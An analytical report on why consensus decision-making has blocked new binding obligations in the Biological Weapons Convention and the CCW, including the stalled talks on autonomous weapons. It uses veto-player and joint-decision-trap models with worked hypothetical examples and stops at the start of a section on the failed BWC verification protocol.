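# How consensus rules kept the biological weapons and autonomous weapons regimes at their founding terms

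## The two treaties and how they take decisions

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans states from developing or possessing biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which a United Nations conference in Geneva adopted in 1980, restricts the use of particular weapons that are not nuclear, chemical or biological, such as mines and incendiary bombs. Members of each treaty meet in Geneva in most years. Roughly every five years they hold a review conference, the meeting where they can decide how the treaty should develop.

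Under both treaties, a decision normally passes only if no state objects, and a long effort to add obligations to each has stalled. A draft agreement on checking compliance with the BWC collapsed in 2001. CCW members have talked since 2014 about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, but they still have no binding rule on these weapons. Their latest review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. It gave a group of experts two more years to work on an instrument and left open whether that instrument will be legally binding, the Turkish news outlet Anews reported. It is hard to tell how much of this record comes from the decision rule and how much from the interests of the states that use it, partly because the rule is not where most people would look for it.

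### What the BWC banned and what it left out

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) contains the central ban. Each member agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Article I also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

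The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents according to their purpose, without listing forbidden organisms or setting permitted quantities. The same culture of anthrax bacteria is legal in a laboratory that tests vaccines and illegal in a weapons programme. The drafters therefore did not have to foresee new organisms, because the ban covers anything made for a hostile purpose. But this approach also made compliance hard for outsiders to judge. In *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker contrasted pathogens with chemical agents such as sarin, which have no legitimate use and which a treaty can therefore ban outright. He wrote that a finding of non-compliance involving pathogens may depend on a subjective assessment of intent.

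The treaty also gave members nine months from its entry into force to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful uses (Article II). They may not pass weapons to anyone or help anyone make them (Article III), and they must enforce the ban at home (Article IV). Article I does not mention using the weapons, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of bacteriological methods in war, and Article VIII leaves that treaty intact.

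The treaty has two procedures for dealing with suspected cheating. Under Article V, members promise to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Under Article VI, a member that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council, submitting all possible evidence, and every member promises to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, and three of them (the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, now Russia) are the treaty's depositaries, which keep its official papers.

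Russia tried both procedures in 2022. According to CBW Events (2022), which reports on chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, the consultative meeting that Russia requested under Article V ended without consensus on an outcome, and the Security Council then rejected the draft resolution that Russia attached to its Article VI complaint. Outside experts gave the allegations little credence, so the episode is weak evidence of how well the procedures would work after a real violation. It does show that consultation can end with only a report that the members disagree.

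The treaty does not provide for inspections or require members to declare their laboratories, and it set up no organisation that could visit them. Tucker called the Security Council option ineffective and argued that the lack of any enforcement mechanism had left the convention unable to prevent systematic violations by the Soviet Union and others. Most later efforts to strengthen the BWC have aimed to fill this gap.

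Article X gives members the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology, and it requires them to carry out the treaty without hampering each other's economic or technological development. In the later bargaining, states that wanted technology could therefore argue that Article X had not been fully carried out, while states that wanted inspections could argue that the treaty still lacked them.

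### What the CCW restricted and what it left out

The CCW is structured differently. Its main treaty, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), sets out who can join, which conflicts the rules apply to and how members can change them, but contains almost nothing about particular weapons. The rules on particular weapons are in protocols, which are separate legal instruments attached to the treaty. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it, and a state that joins the CCW must accept at least two.

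The 1980 conference adopted three protocols. Protocol I deals with weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, Protocol II with mines and booby traps, and Protocol III with incendiary weapons. All three regulated the use of these weapons in war but, unlike the BWC, did not stop states from making or keeping them. The treaty at first covered only wars between states and certain wars of national liberation, so it excluded most civil wars.

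The treaty left out several proposals. The United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980) records that delegates ran out of time to agree on fuel-air explosives, anti-personnel fragmentation weapons and flechettes (small metal darts). The conference adopted a resolution on small-calibre weapons instead of a protocol. Eight governments (Canada, Japan and six from Western Europe) proposed a consultative committee of experts, but the conference only took note of the idea. Many delegations thought that later conferences could take up the missing weapons under Article 8, the treaty's follow-up clause.

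To some extent that happened. Members adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons in 1995 and another on explosive remnants of war in 2003, and in 2001 they amended the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW) itself so that it covers civil wars. The phrase "founding terms", meaning the legally binding obligations a treaty contained when states adopted it, therefore fits the BWC better than the CCW. The CCW has never had a protocol that specifically prohibits or restricts autonomous weapons, and its set of protocols has stayed the same since 2003. The general law of war still applies to autonomous weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm.

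### Strengthening and political understandings

For both treaties, this report uses "strengthening" to mean adding or tightening legally binding obligations. Diplomats use the word more loosely, saying that a conference strengthened the BWC when it agreed on a declaration, a reporting form or another series of meetings. Some of these are useful, but they don't add to what the treaty requires states to do.

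At the BWC's Sixth Review Conference, for example, members declared that the convention is comprehensive in scope and covers all naturally or artificially created or altered agents, regardless of origin or method of production. The declaration appears in the conference's final document, which a United Nations paper for the following conference reproduces. It was worth recording because synthetic biology was on the way, but it is a political understanding of what Article I already means. A lawyer could cite it when interpreting the article, so interpreting an obligation and creating one are not perfectly separate. Still, no government had to ratify anything or took on a duty that it could not already find in the text.

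The BWC's confidence-building measures are another case. In these reports, members share information about their relevant biological activities. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), members agreed on the current form of the measures in the final declaration of the Third Review Conference. They did not use the amendment clause, and a government that submits no report breaks a political promise but does not violate any article of the treaty.

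Members of both treaties have produced declarations and work programmes for decades, so if such steps counted as strengthening, there would be little lack of progress to explain.

### Consensus, and where the requirement comes from

A body decides by consensus when no state present formally objects, and no vote is held. An automatic United Nations transcript of a BWC working group session in August 2026 shows how this works in practice. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, had a draft in which green marked agreed text and yellow marked text that delegations had provisionally accepted in informal talks. He told the room that he would take silence as agreement. When he asked whether the first yellow paragraph could turn green, Iran said that it had no objection to the paragraph itself but wanted it to stay open until related passages were settled. Meyer complained at some length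 but left the paragraph yellow.

Unanimity is stricter than consensus because it requires every member to agree. Under consensus, a government can stay silent and let through a text that it would never have voted for. Once a state is willing to object openly, consensus works the same way as unanimity. A holdout is a state whose refusal stops a decision that most others support. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) reports that Ireland objected to the power of holdouts at the 2021 CCW review conference, saying that consensus had handed "the power of veto to a small number of states".

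The consensus requirement can come from a treaty article, a conference's rules of procedure, the instructions to a particular body, or habit alone. Its source affects how hard it is to get round. Members can drop a habit quickly if enough of them want to, but changing a treaty article takes an amendment that governments then have to accept one by one.

### How the BWC decides

The BWC's amendment clause does not require consensus. Under Article XI, any member may propose an amendment. Once a majority of members have accepted it, the amendment enters into force for those members, and for each remaining member when it accepts. If the treaty had 180 members, an amendment creating inspections would take effect once 91 had accepted it, but only for those 91. The other 89 would remain under the old text unless they also accepted the amendment.

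Under Article XI of the Biological Weapons Convention, an amendment enters into force once a majority of states parties accept it, but only for the states "accepting the amendments". No member can veto an amendment or be bound by one it has not accepted. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, describes amendments as entering into force "for each State Party" upon acceptance by a majority, which could be read as saying that the majority binds everyone.

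Article XI does not specify, however, how members settle the wording of an amendment before governments accept it. Article XII provides for one review conference five years after entry into force, or earlier if a majority asks for it, but it also has no decision rule. The rules of procedure set that rule instead.

The BWC Review Conference's earlier *Rules of Procedure of the Conference* does allow votes. Under Rule 28, delegations decide procedural questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. On substantive questions, they must make every effort to reach consensus, and nobody may call a vote until those efforts are exhausted. If a matter still comes to a vote, the president defers the vote for 48 hours and uses the time to seek general agreement. If there is still no agreement, the conference votes, and a proposal needs two thirds of those present and voting, including more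 than half of all the states taking part in the conference.

The further condition matters because abstentions do not count as votes. At a conference of 120 states, if 100 vote yes or no, a proposal needs 67 in favour. If 40 abstain and 80 vote, two thirds would be 54, but the proposal needs 61, more than half of the 120. A group of states that dislikes a proposal but does not want to oppose it openly can therefore still defeat it by abstaining, though a single state cannot.

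The voting rule is very probably still in force. At the August 2026 session, Meyer reminded delegates that their working group uses the rules of the 2022 Ninth Review Conference, and said these were the same rules that previous BWC meetings had used. The rule numbers he cited for admitting observers also match the older text.

Delegations decide by consensus out of habit. At the Ninth Review Conference they reached agreement by removing disputed text. CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) called the result "consensus by deletion", combined with "consensus by deferral", because the conference passed its key decisions on to a new working group. The largest deletion was the article-by-article review of the treaty. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) recounts that on the last day the president, the Italian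 ambassador Leonardo Bencini, announced that this review and the solemn declaration would be dropped because there was no consensus on their contents. A delegation could have pressed for a vote under Rule 28, but the conference preferred a thinner document that nobody opposed.

Members then wrote the habit of consensus into the new working group's mandate, the agreed wording that sets out what a negotiating body may produce and by when. Mackby and Katakam (2023) report in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* that the mandate covers measures to strengthen the convention, including "possibly legally binding" ones. It gave the group fifteen days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026. Members urged the group to finish before the end of 2025, but it did not. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes two sentences on decision-making that are in tension. The first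 applies the review conference's rules of procedure, which permit votes, to the group. The second is "The Working Group will conduct its work by consensus." Because the second is more specific, it leaves little room for voting.

Tucker notes that the group that negotiated the failed compliance protocol in the 1990s also needed a consensus of all 56 participating countries for its draft. Decision-making by consensus is still in dispute. In August 2026 Meyer named it as one of the two most contentious issues left in the draft report and set it aside so that the rest could progress.

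The BWC does not require consensus, and its conference rules do not strictly require it. Members have chosen it for each body, and they could in principle choose differently at the next review conference. A conference could then adopt a declaration or launch a negotiation by a two-thirds vote, over the objections of a few members, but any resulting amendment or protocol would bind only the governments that accepted it.

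### How the CCW decides

Article 8 of the CCW allows a majority of members to require a conference on new protocols or amendments. Any member may propose an additional protocol on a category of weapons that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, notifies all members and asks whether they want a conference. If a majority of members, numbering at least eighteen, agree, he must promptly convene one and invite all states, including those that never joined the CCW. Amendments follow a parallel procedure, except that states outside the CCW attend only as observers and only states already bound by a protocol may adopt amendments to it.

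*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, puts the present majority at 65 members and proposes the procedure as an option for autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference Working Group on a General Treaty* (1980) shows that the threshold was still undecided about a week before the negotiations ended. One of the chairman's alternatives was a majority of at least eighteen members that need not exceed forty. The drafters kept the minimum of eighteen but dropped the cap of forty, which would have allowed forty governments to force a conference today.

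The majority rule applies only to convening a conference. Once the conference meets, it "may agree" upon additional protocols, which states adopt "in the same manner as this Convention". The phrase does not mention consensus, so what it requires depends on how states adopted the convention itself. They did so by consensus on 10 October 1980, according to a note from the International Committee of the Red Cross that the Swedish legal site lagen.nu reproduces.

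The phrase "in the same manner" could also refer to the procedure used in 1980, a diplomatic conference with its own rules, and not to the fact that nobody objected. The 1980 conference's final report states only that it "adopted" the instruments. General treaty law would give this reading some support, since Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a two-thirds vote the default for adopting a text at an international conference. But CCW members have run their treaty on consensus for so long that a government proposing a vote would have to win a dispute over the meaning of Article 8 before the conference could turn to the weapons themselves. If the phrase does require consensus, a state outside the CCW could accept the open invitation and block a protocol, because all states at such a conference participate fully in agreeing one.

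A regular review conference can also take up new protocols, without waiting for 65 members to ask for a special meeting. A United Nations report on the Third Review Conference, in 2006, confirms that it can do so "in conformity with Article 8". The BWC rules set out majorities and deferrals for taking decisions, but Rule 34 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) is a single sentence stating that the conference takes decisions in accordance with Article 8, which in turn refers back to what happened in 1980.

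The BWC rules also let a delegate appeal the president's ruling on a point of order, and a majority settles the appeal. The CCW draft sends such appeals "to the Conference for decision" without mentioning a majority, and it uses the same wording for motions to adjourn or to close a debate. The draft also does not separate procedure from substance. If everything requires consensus, a state can use a procedural point to hold up business that it would find awkward to oppose directly. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how, in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted the participation of observers. Members ended up meeting in informal mode.

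The talks on autonomous weapons also have an explicit instruction to work by consensus. CCW members have discussed the subject since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name is a meeting of government delegations open to all members. In 2023 they gave the group a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument ...", as reprinted in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of their annual meeting. Under the next paragraphs, the group must also conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus. "Elements" are less than a treaty text, and an instrument of unspecified nature might turn out to be a political declaration. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, concluded in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025) that states had no mandate to negotiate a legal instrument, however much the chair's draft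 had come to look like a treaty.

Consensus is therefore harder to abandon in the CCW than in the BWC. States at a BWC review conference could vote under the existing rules, whereas states at a CCW conference would first have to reinterpret Article 8 or adopt new rules of procedure, and by custom either step would require consensus.

### A rule the objector could decline

All of this is harder to understand because a new protocol binds only the states that accept it. Under Articles 4 and 5 of the CCW, each state chooses whether to accept a protocol, which enters into force for the states that have accepted it six months after the twentieth acceptance. In a war between a state that has accepted a protocol and one that has not, the second state has no obligations under it. A state can withdraw from a protocol on a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until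 the conflict is over.

A CCW protocol needs only twenty states to accept it before it can enter into force. There is no protocol on autonomous weapons because no conference has adopted a text for states to accept. A shortage of willing governments is unlikely to be the obstacle. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument in August 2026, although some of them are outside the CCW and supporting an instrument in a speech is easier than ratifying one.

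A state can avoid a protocol's legal duties by declining to sign it. If it instead objects when the protocol is up for adoption, or earlier when members settle a mandate, it prevents the other members from using the treaty to make a rule among themselves. Under Article XI of the BWC, an amendment likewise binds only the states that accept it.

In 1980, some delegations drafting the CCW wanted entry into force to depend on ratification by the five permanent members of the Security Council, arguing that a weapons treaty without the main military powers would achieve little. Others objected strongly to giving any group of states a special status. The United Nations working group could not agree, and the final text requires ratification by any twenty states, while the preamble describes participation by the "militarily significant States" as desirable. No great power can therefore stop a protocol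 from entering into force once a conference has adopted it, but under the consensus rule any state can block its adoption.

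## Why a unanimity rule favours the existing terms

When any state can block a new rule, members can adopt only changes that every one of them prefers to the existing rules. A simple model from political science shows which changes pass that test and how far they can go.

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, built the model to compare national governments. He defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Presidents, chambers of parliament and coalition parties can be veto players, and so can any state willing to object openly in a treaty body that works by consensus. Each player has an ideal point, the policy it would choose if it decided alone, and prefers whichever proposal is closer to that point. The win set is the set of proposals that enough players prefer to the existing terms to pass under a given decision rule. If the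 win set is empty, the existing terms stay.

### Five states on one scale

A hypothetical treaty can range in strictness from 0 (no obligations) to 10 (a complete ban with inspections), and its existing terms are at 2. Its five members' preferred levels are 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and each member accepts any proposal that is closer to its preferred level than 2 is.

The state that prefers 3 is one step away from the existing terms, so it accepts anything less than one step from 3, or between 2 and 4. The state that prefers 5 is three steps away and accepts anything between 2 and 8. The other three are at least five steps away and prefer any strengthening, up to the maximum of 10, to leaving the treaty as it is.

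| Votes needed | Proposals that can pass | State whose refusal sets the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | Between 2 and 4 | The one that prefers 3 |
| Four of five | Between 2 and 8 | The one that prefers 5 |
| Three of five | Anything above 2, up to 10 | None |

All five governments want a stricter treaty, and four of them want at least 5, but under unanimity they cannot reach even 4. If the first state prefers the existing terms, at 2, instead of 3, it rejects every change. The win set under unanimity is then empty, no matter how many other states want a change or how strongly. Under the three-vote rule, the first state's change of preference makes no difference.

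The two rules also differ in which terms can last. If three votes of five are enough, members could adopt 10, but a later majority would vote to lower it. The only terms that no majority would change are at 7, the preference of the middle state. Under unanimity, any terms from 3 to 9 can last, because changing them in either direction takes the treaty further from what at least one member wants. So if the five states agree to strengthen the treaty modestly, to 3.5, they cannot then agree on any further change, even though no state's preferences have changed.

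Tsebelis proves that adding veto players never enlarges the win set. In this example, a sixth member that prefers 6 would leave the range of possible agreements at 2 to 4, while one that prefers 2.5 would cut it to between 2 and 3. He also proves that moving the players' preferences further apart along the same line does not enlarge the win set. So persuading one state may change nothing. If two states prefer 2 and one comes round to 5, the other still refuses every change.

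He treats the size of the win set as a measure of how easily policy can change, partly because change takes time and effort. If the strictest text that can pass would raise the terms only from 2 to 2.3, governments may decide that it isn't worth years of negotiation and ratification. A large win set is also more likely to contain a proposal that meets outside constraints, such as what a national parliament will ratify.

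Whoever drafts the proposal also has some influence. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, uses the term "agenda setter" for a player that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and expects that player to propose the point it likes best within the win set. If the win set runs from 2 to 4, a chair who favours strict terms would propose something just under 4, and a chair who sides with the first state would propose 3. Chairs in Geneva come closest to this power on the last day of a conference, when delegations have no time to rewrite the text. But the power shrinks with the win set, and if the win set is empty, no proposal can pass.

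### Loosening is just as hard

Now suppose the existing terms are at 8, with the same five members. The states that prefer 3, 5 and 7 all want a looser treaty. Under majority rule, their three votes could move the terms to any point between 6 and 8. Under unanimity they can't, because the states that prefer 8 and 9 would refuse.

Unanimity therefore protects whatever terms exist, weak or strong. On this point the veto-player model differs from a better-known idea about international cooperation. In a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal wrote that where states can act only by agreement among all the significant parties, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". This became known as the law of the least ambitious programme. According to Hovi and Sprinz in *The Limits of the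 Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, the law assumes that a decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to, that governments judge proposals by their expected consequences, and that each government cares only about its own gains and losses.

Underdal had in mind states that did not yet have an agreement. If their talks fail, each goes its own way, and the state that wants the least cooperation gets what it wants by refusing. But when members of an existing treaty fail to agree, the old rules continue. Hovi and Sprinz show that this favours the old rules, whether they are the least ambitious option on the table, the most ambitious or somewhere in between.

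At a European Union conference on treaty changes in 1996 and 1997, for example, Britain proposed several limits on the powers of the European Court of Justice that would have reduced cooperation below its existing level. None of them passed, because amending the treaties required unanimity and Britain had nowhere near that much support. The UN sanctions on Iraq are a similar case. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed them in 1990, but once they were in force, any permanent member could keep them in force by vetoing their removal.

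Similarly, a government that came to regret a CCW protocol could withdraw from it, but could not loosen it for everyone else without their consent. Supporters of the ban on biological weapons have good reason to value this, because the rule that has kept inspections out of the BWC would also stop a few governments from using a conference agreement to write exceptions into Article I.

Underdal later qualified this, arguing that only states indispensable to an agreement have a veto in practice. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for instance, entered into force even though the United States had repudiated it. The qualification matters less where the procedure requires consensus, because a state that has never owned a particular weapon, and never will, can stop a conference from adopting a text about it as effectively as the largest producer can.

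The least ambitious proposal in a win set does not always prevail, because the order of decisions can matter. In the example of the treaty at 2, suppose there are two proposals, 3 and 3.8, and all five states prefer either one to the existing terms. If the conference takes up 3.8 first, the state that prefers 3 can block it, knowing that the others will accept 3 rather than keep the existing terms. If the conference takes up 3 first, the stricter states can block it, knowing that the first state would still prefer 3.8 to 2. Hovi and Sprinz use a similar example to show that unanimity can produce the more ambitious of two reforms. Delegations can guard against such sequencing by keeping every paragraph open until they have seen the rest, as Iran did in the BWC working group in August 2026.

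### The joint-decision trap

Governments could in principle avoid this problem by changing the decision rule, but Scharpf (1988) explains in *The Joint-Decision Trap* why they tend not to. He wanted to know why the European Community had neither grown into a federal state nor fallen apart, and he found a similar pattern in the programmes that West Germany's federal government ran jointly with the regional governments. In both systems the central body could act only with the unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement of the member governments.

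Economists had defended unanimity by arguing that a change everyone accepts leaves nobody worse off. Scharpf replied that this holds for a single decision, when parties that fail to agree remain free to act separately. Once they have a common policy, that policy stays in force when they fail to agree. As circumstances change, the policy serves even its original aims less and less well, but the members cannot amend it as long as one of them still prefers it.

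Scharpf's main example was the European Community's agricultural policy. Governments had set high prices to support farmers' incomes. The prices encouraged farmers to produce surpluses, which led to growing subsidies, and many small farmers still earned too little. West Germany had wanted the high prices and was also a large net contributor to the budget. By the time it understood what the policy would cost, Scharpf wrote, it was caught in a system where any correction required unanimous agreement.

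The rule survives because the governments that hold the veto would have to agree to give it up. Scharpf argued that each of them prefers the existing arrangement both to handing control to the centre and to losing the common policy. He also observed that unanimity can develop where no text requires it. Risk-averse governments may prefer it even when a majority vote would favour them on the current issue, since they might be in the minority on the next. The BWC's habit of consensus fits this closely. Scharpf expected the habit to be weaker in large groups, because unanimous agreement among many governments takes a lot of effort. The BWC is a counterexample, with many times the twelve members that the Community had when he wrote.

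His trap had a second part that does not apply to the weapons treaties. Members of the Community could lose the power to act on their own in the fields that European rules covered, so a deadlock in Brussels could leave nobody able to deal with a problem. Members of the BWC and the CCW can still adopt stricter rules at home or among themselves. In a deadlock, they lose the use of the treaty's membership and meetings, and any leverage over the states that refuse.

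### Drift

Political scientists call the deterioration that Scharpf described "drift". According to Galvin and Hacker (2020), drift occurs when nobody updates a policy or institution to reflect changing circumstances and its outcomes shift as a result. The usual example is a minimum wage fixed in dollars, which buys less each year with inflation although the law stays the same. A weapons treaty drifts when technology changes and its unamended rules lose their practical effect.

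Unanimity protects the wording of the existing terms, but their practical effect can still drift. Suppose the treaty at 2 has another member that prefers 1, and the others refuse to loosen the terms. Then a new technology lets states do much of what the treaty was meant to prevent, and the treaty's practical effect falls from 2 to 1. The member that preferred 1 now has what it wanted without having proposed anything, and the others need its consent to restore what they lost.

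Drift can also turn an opponent of change into a supporter. If the treaty's effect falls from 2 to 1, a state that was content at 2 would now accept any proposal between 1 and 3. A holdout that refused change because it liked the treaty's original effect may therefore come to favour an update, but one that always found the treaty too strict has an added reason to block it.

Farrell (2010), in *Political Veto Points and the Politics of Drift*, points to the same problem in the United States Senate, where the filibuster makes new bills harder to pass and also causes trouble for existing laws. *Policy drift and its reversal*, a study of American prescription drug coverage, defines drift as what occurs when actors block attempts to adjust a policy to changing realities. Galvin and Hacker use the term more broadly, to cover neglect as well. The difference matters for treaties because a rule can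 be losing its effect for years before any government proposes an update that another could refuse.

One remedy is to let a body other than the full membership adjust the rules. An abstract for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy* describes a formal model in which a legislature that needs a large majority can still limit drift by delegating to an agency with some independence. Neither the BWC nor the CCW has an agency that can adapt its rules. The BWC's purpose-based ban reduces the need for one, but it cannot provide a way to check compliance.

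### What governments gain from consensus

Despite these drawbacks, there is a serious case for a unanimity rule. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) treat choosing a decision rule as weighing the harm a member expects from decisions taken against its wishes against the time and effort of reaching agreement. As more members have to agree, the expected harm falls, reaching zero under unanimity, but the time and effort increase. They increase very steeply near unanimity, because the others then need every member's consent, and any member can hold out for a larger share of the gains. A sensible member picks the rule that minimises the sum of the two.

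Invented figures for a group of five show how the best rule depends on the stakes. The two cases take the same effort to reach a decision and differ only in the harm from being overruled.

| Members who must agree | Cost of deciding | Cost of being overruled, routine matter | Total | Cost of being overruled, vital matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 30 | 31 |
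| 3 | 2 | 3 | **5** | 20 | 22 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | **12** |

Three votes of five has the lowest total cost for the routine matter, and unanimity has the lowest for the vital one, even though reaching a decision unanimously costs six times as much as it does with three votes. Writing about property rights, Buchanan and Tullock argued that a person whom a collective decision could badly damage will accept only a rule close to unanimity. They pointed to towns that require near-consensus among neighbours before changing the permitted use of a plot of land. Governments think of the weapons they rely on for their defence in much the same way. In another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, the two economists suggest that a rational person would always support unanimity if reaching decisions cost almost nothing.

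Consensus may also help a treaty attract members. A government worried about where a treaty might lead can join more easily if it knows the others cannot rewrite the terms over its objection. Other things being equal, a text that the main military powers have agreed to is also worth more than one they opposed. Some delegations made this point when they drafted the CCW.

This argument is weaker for the BWC and the CCW than for a national legislature. In Buchanan and Tullock's model, the group's decision binds the members who voted against it, but a state that lost a vote on a CCW protocol or a BWC amendment could decline to accept it. Being overruled therefore does a state less harm, and by their reasoning the best rule is further from unanimity. Some harm remains. Once a hundred governments have outlawed a weapon, a state outside the agreement may find that allies will not host the weapon,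 suppliers will not sell parts for it and its own voters object. But a government that wants a veto to protect it from such pressure is asking for more than the freedom to stay out, which it already has.

### The effect of numbers and stages

Buchanan and Tullock also explain why a small step down from unanimity can make agreement much easier. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they compare a group whose members must all agree with a larger group in which any members can make up the same number. Getting 65 particular states to agree is harder than getting any 65 out of 128, because in the larger group supporters can replace a stubborn state with another. They mention towns where the owners of 20% of the neighbouring property can block a change in land use. Getting consent from the remaining 80% is much easier than getting it from everyone, since no single owner can demand a price for it.

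Under a unanimity rule, decisions become harder to reach as membership grows, even if each state rarely objects. The CCW's majority of 65 fits a membership of 128. Suppose each of 128 states has a 1% chance of objecting to a given decision, independently of the others. The probability that none objects is 0.99 to the power of 128, or about 0.28, so at least one state objects about 72% of the time. With five states, the figure would be only 5%. Under a two-thirds rule with everyone voting, 43 of the 128 states would have to object to stop the decision, which would practically never happen at 1% each.

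A new rule also requires members to agree at six stages: on the agenda, who may take part, the mandate, renewing the mandate if time runs out, the text, and its adoption. States have withheld agreement at several of these stages in both treaties. If each stage independently has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that all six pass is about 53% (0.9^6). The 90% figure is generous, because it requires each of 128 states, acting independently, to object only about once in 1,200 decisions.

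The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because allies consult one another and states with similar arsenals tend to have similar objections. If all 128 always acted alike, the chance of an objection would be 1% instead of 72%. The stages are also linked. A government that objected to the mandate will probably object to the text, so if a proposal has survived five stages, either it has no determined opponents or its supporters have weakened it enough to satisfy them. The BWC's "consensus by deletion" in 2022 would also count as a success in this kind of calculation.

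Repeated attempts give another reason to doubt that failure is a matter of independent chance. If each attempt had a 53% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 90% of the time. Members of both treaties have been trying for far longer than that, and lasting interests explain this record better than bad luck does. The arithmetic does establish that in a large body even rare objections are enough to stop most decisions, and that an opponent can choose the stage at which objecting is least embarrassing.

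### How a blocked proposal can still pass

The one-dimensional model leaves out several ways in which states have reached agreement under unanimity, such as linking two issues. For example, a treaty might have two scales, one for inspections and one for sharing technology, with existing terms of 2 on both. State A most prefers inspections at 2 and technology at 8, while State B most prefers the reverse, so the existing terms are 6 steps from each state's ideal.

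If the conference proposes only to raise inspections to 5, A ends up 6.7 steps from its ideal (the square root of 3² plus 6²) and refuses. B refuses a proposal to raise only technology to 5 for the same reason. If a single proposal raises both to 5, each state is 4.2 steps from its ideal, and both accept. The BWC seems well suited to such a bargain, since some members want more of the technology exchange in Article X and others want inspections. But a third state that is satisfied with 2 on both scales would refuse the package, since it now has two changes to object to.

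States can also win consent by offering money or concessions on unrelated matters. Scharpf regarded such package deals and side payments as the normal way to settle conflicts where many parties hold a veto, but he identified conditions in which they fail. Compensation is difficult when governments do not measure the loss in money, as with a loss of sovereignty, or when a proposal's drawbacks are definite but its benefits are diffuse and uncertain. Weapons treaties tend to have both problems. A government can name the laboratories that inspectors would enter or the weapon it would give up, but the benefit is a somewhat lower chance of an attack or war that might never have happened.

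In a third condition, everyone stands to lose and the members spend their effort on avoiding their own share of the loss. Scharpf thought that governments could do better if they treated a decision as a common problem and set aside, for the moment, who would pay for the solution. He found that this approach needed more trust than either West Germany's regional governments or the Community's members had, and that it easily gave way to ordinary bargaining. Open confrontation was the least promising approach for anyone who wanted change and suited those who were happy with the existing policy, because a quarrel that ends without agreement leaves that policy in place.

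Finally, a government may give way because it does not want to object alone. Hovi and Sprinz describe such a case in the 1980s, when a European directive on pollution from large combustion plants needed unanimity. Britain wanted the least ambitious terms. Other governments compensated the states that had sided with Britain until it was isolated, and it then chose to make concessions. Britain's ideal point in the model may not have moved, but refusing had become harder. Giving way is easier under consensus in Geneva than under strict unanimity, because a reluctant state need only stay silent.

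This reluctance can also hide opposition. If one government is willing to object every time, others that share its view can keep quiet and avoid the blame. The number of open objectors then understates the opposition, and supporters who win over the one open objector may find that another takes its place. Isolation also hurts some states more than others. Britain needed its partners' cooperation on many other subjects every week, while a state that has already broken with most of the others has less to lose.

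### Evidence on decision rules

Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) report that some international bodies make binding decisions by majority while others require unanimity or let members opt out, a variety they consider as wide as that among states. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures on environmental agreements that Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn compiled from a database of international regimes. Unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the decision rules written into the agreements and 79% of the rules that members used in practice. Qualified majority voting, which requires more than a simple majority, made up 22% of the written rules and 8% of those used. The BWC's unused voting rule fits this pattern.

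These figures record how often bodies use each rule, not whether treaties whose members vote end up with stricter obligations, on which evidence is limited. A simple comparison of voting and consensus treaties would mislead, because governments choose the rule with the subject in mind. They are more willing to accept votes where they trust the other members or have little at stake, and they might have agreed on strict terms there under consensus too.

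A better test would be a body that changed its decision rule during a dispute, and Hovi and Sprinz describe one. In the late 1980s, European governments were negotiating under unanimity over rules that would bring catalytic converters into cars. The talks stalled over small cars because many states were reluctant. After the rule changed to majority voting, the governments agreed on an ambitious standard, though Hovi and Sprinz add that other factors contributed. The outvoted states also had to apply the standard, which no majority at a BWC or CCW conference could require.

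## How the BWC verification protocol failed

Between 1991 and 2001, members of the BWC tried to add the declarations and inspections that the treaty lacks. They worked by consensus, and how far they got depended on American policy. The United States refused negotiations in 1991, agreed to them in 1994 and rejected the result in 2001.

### From a technical study to a mandate

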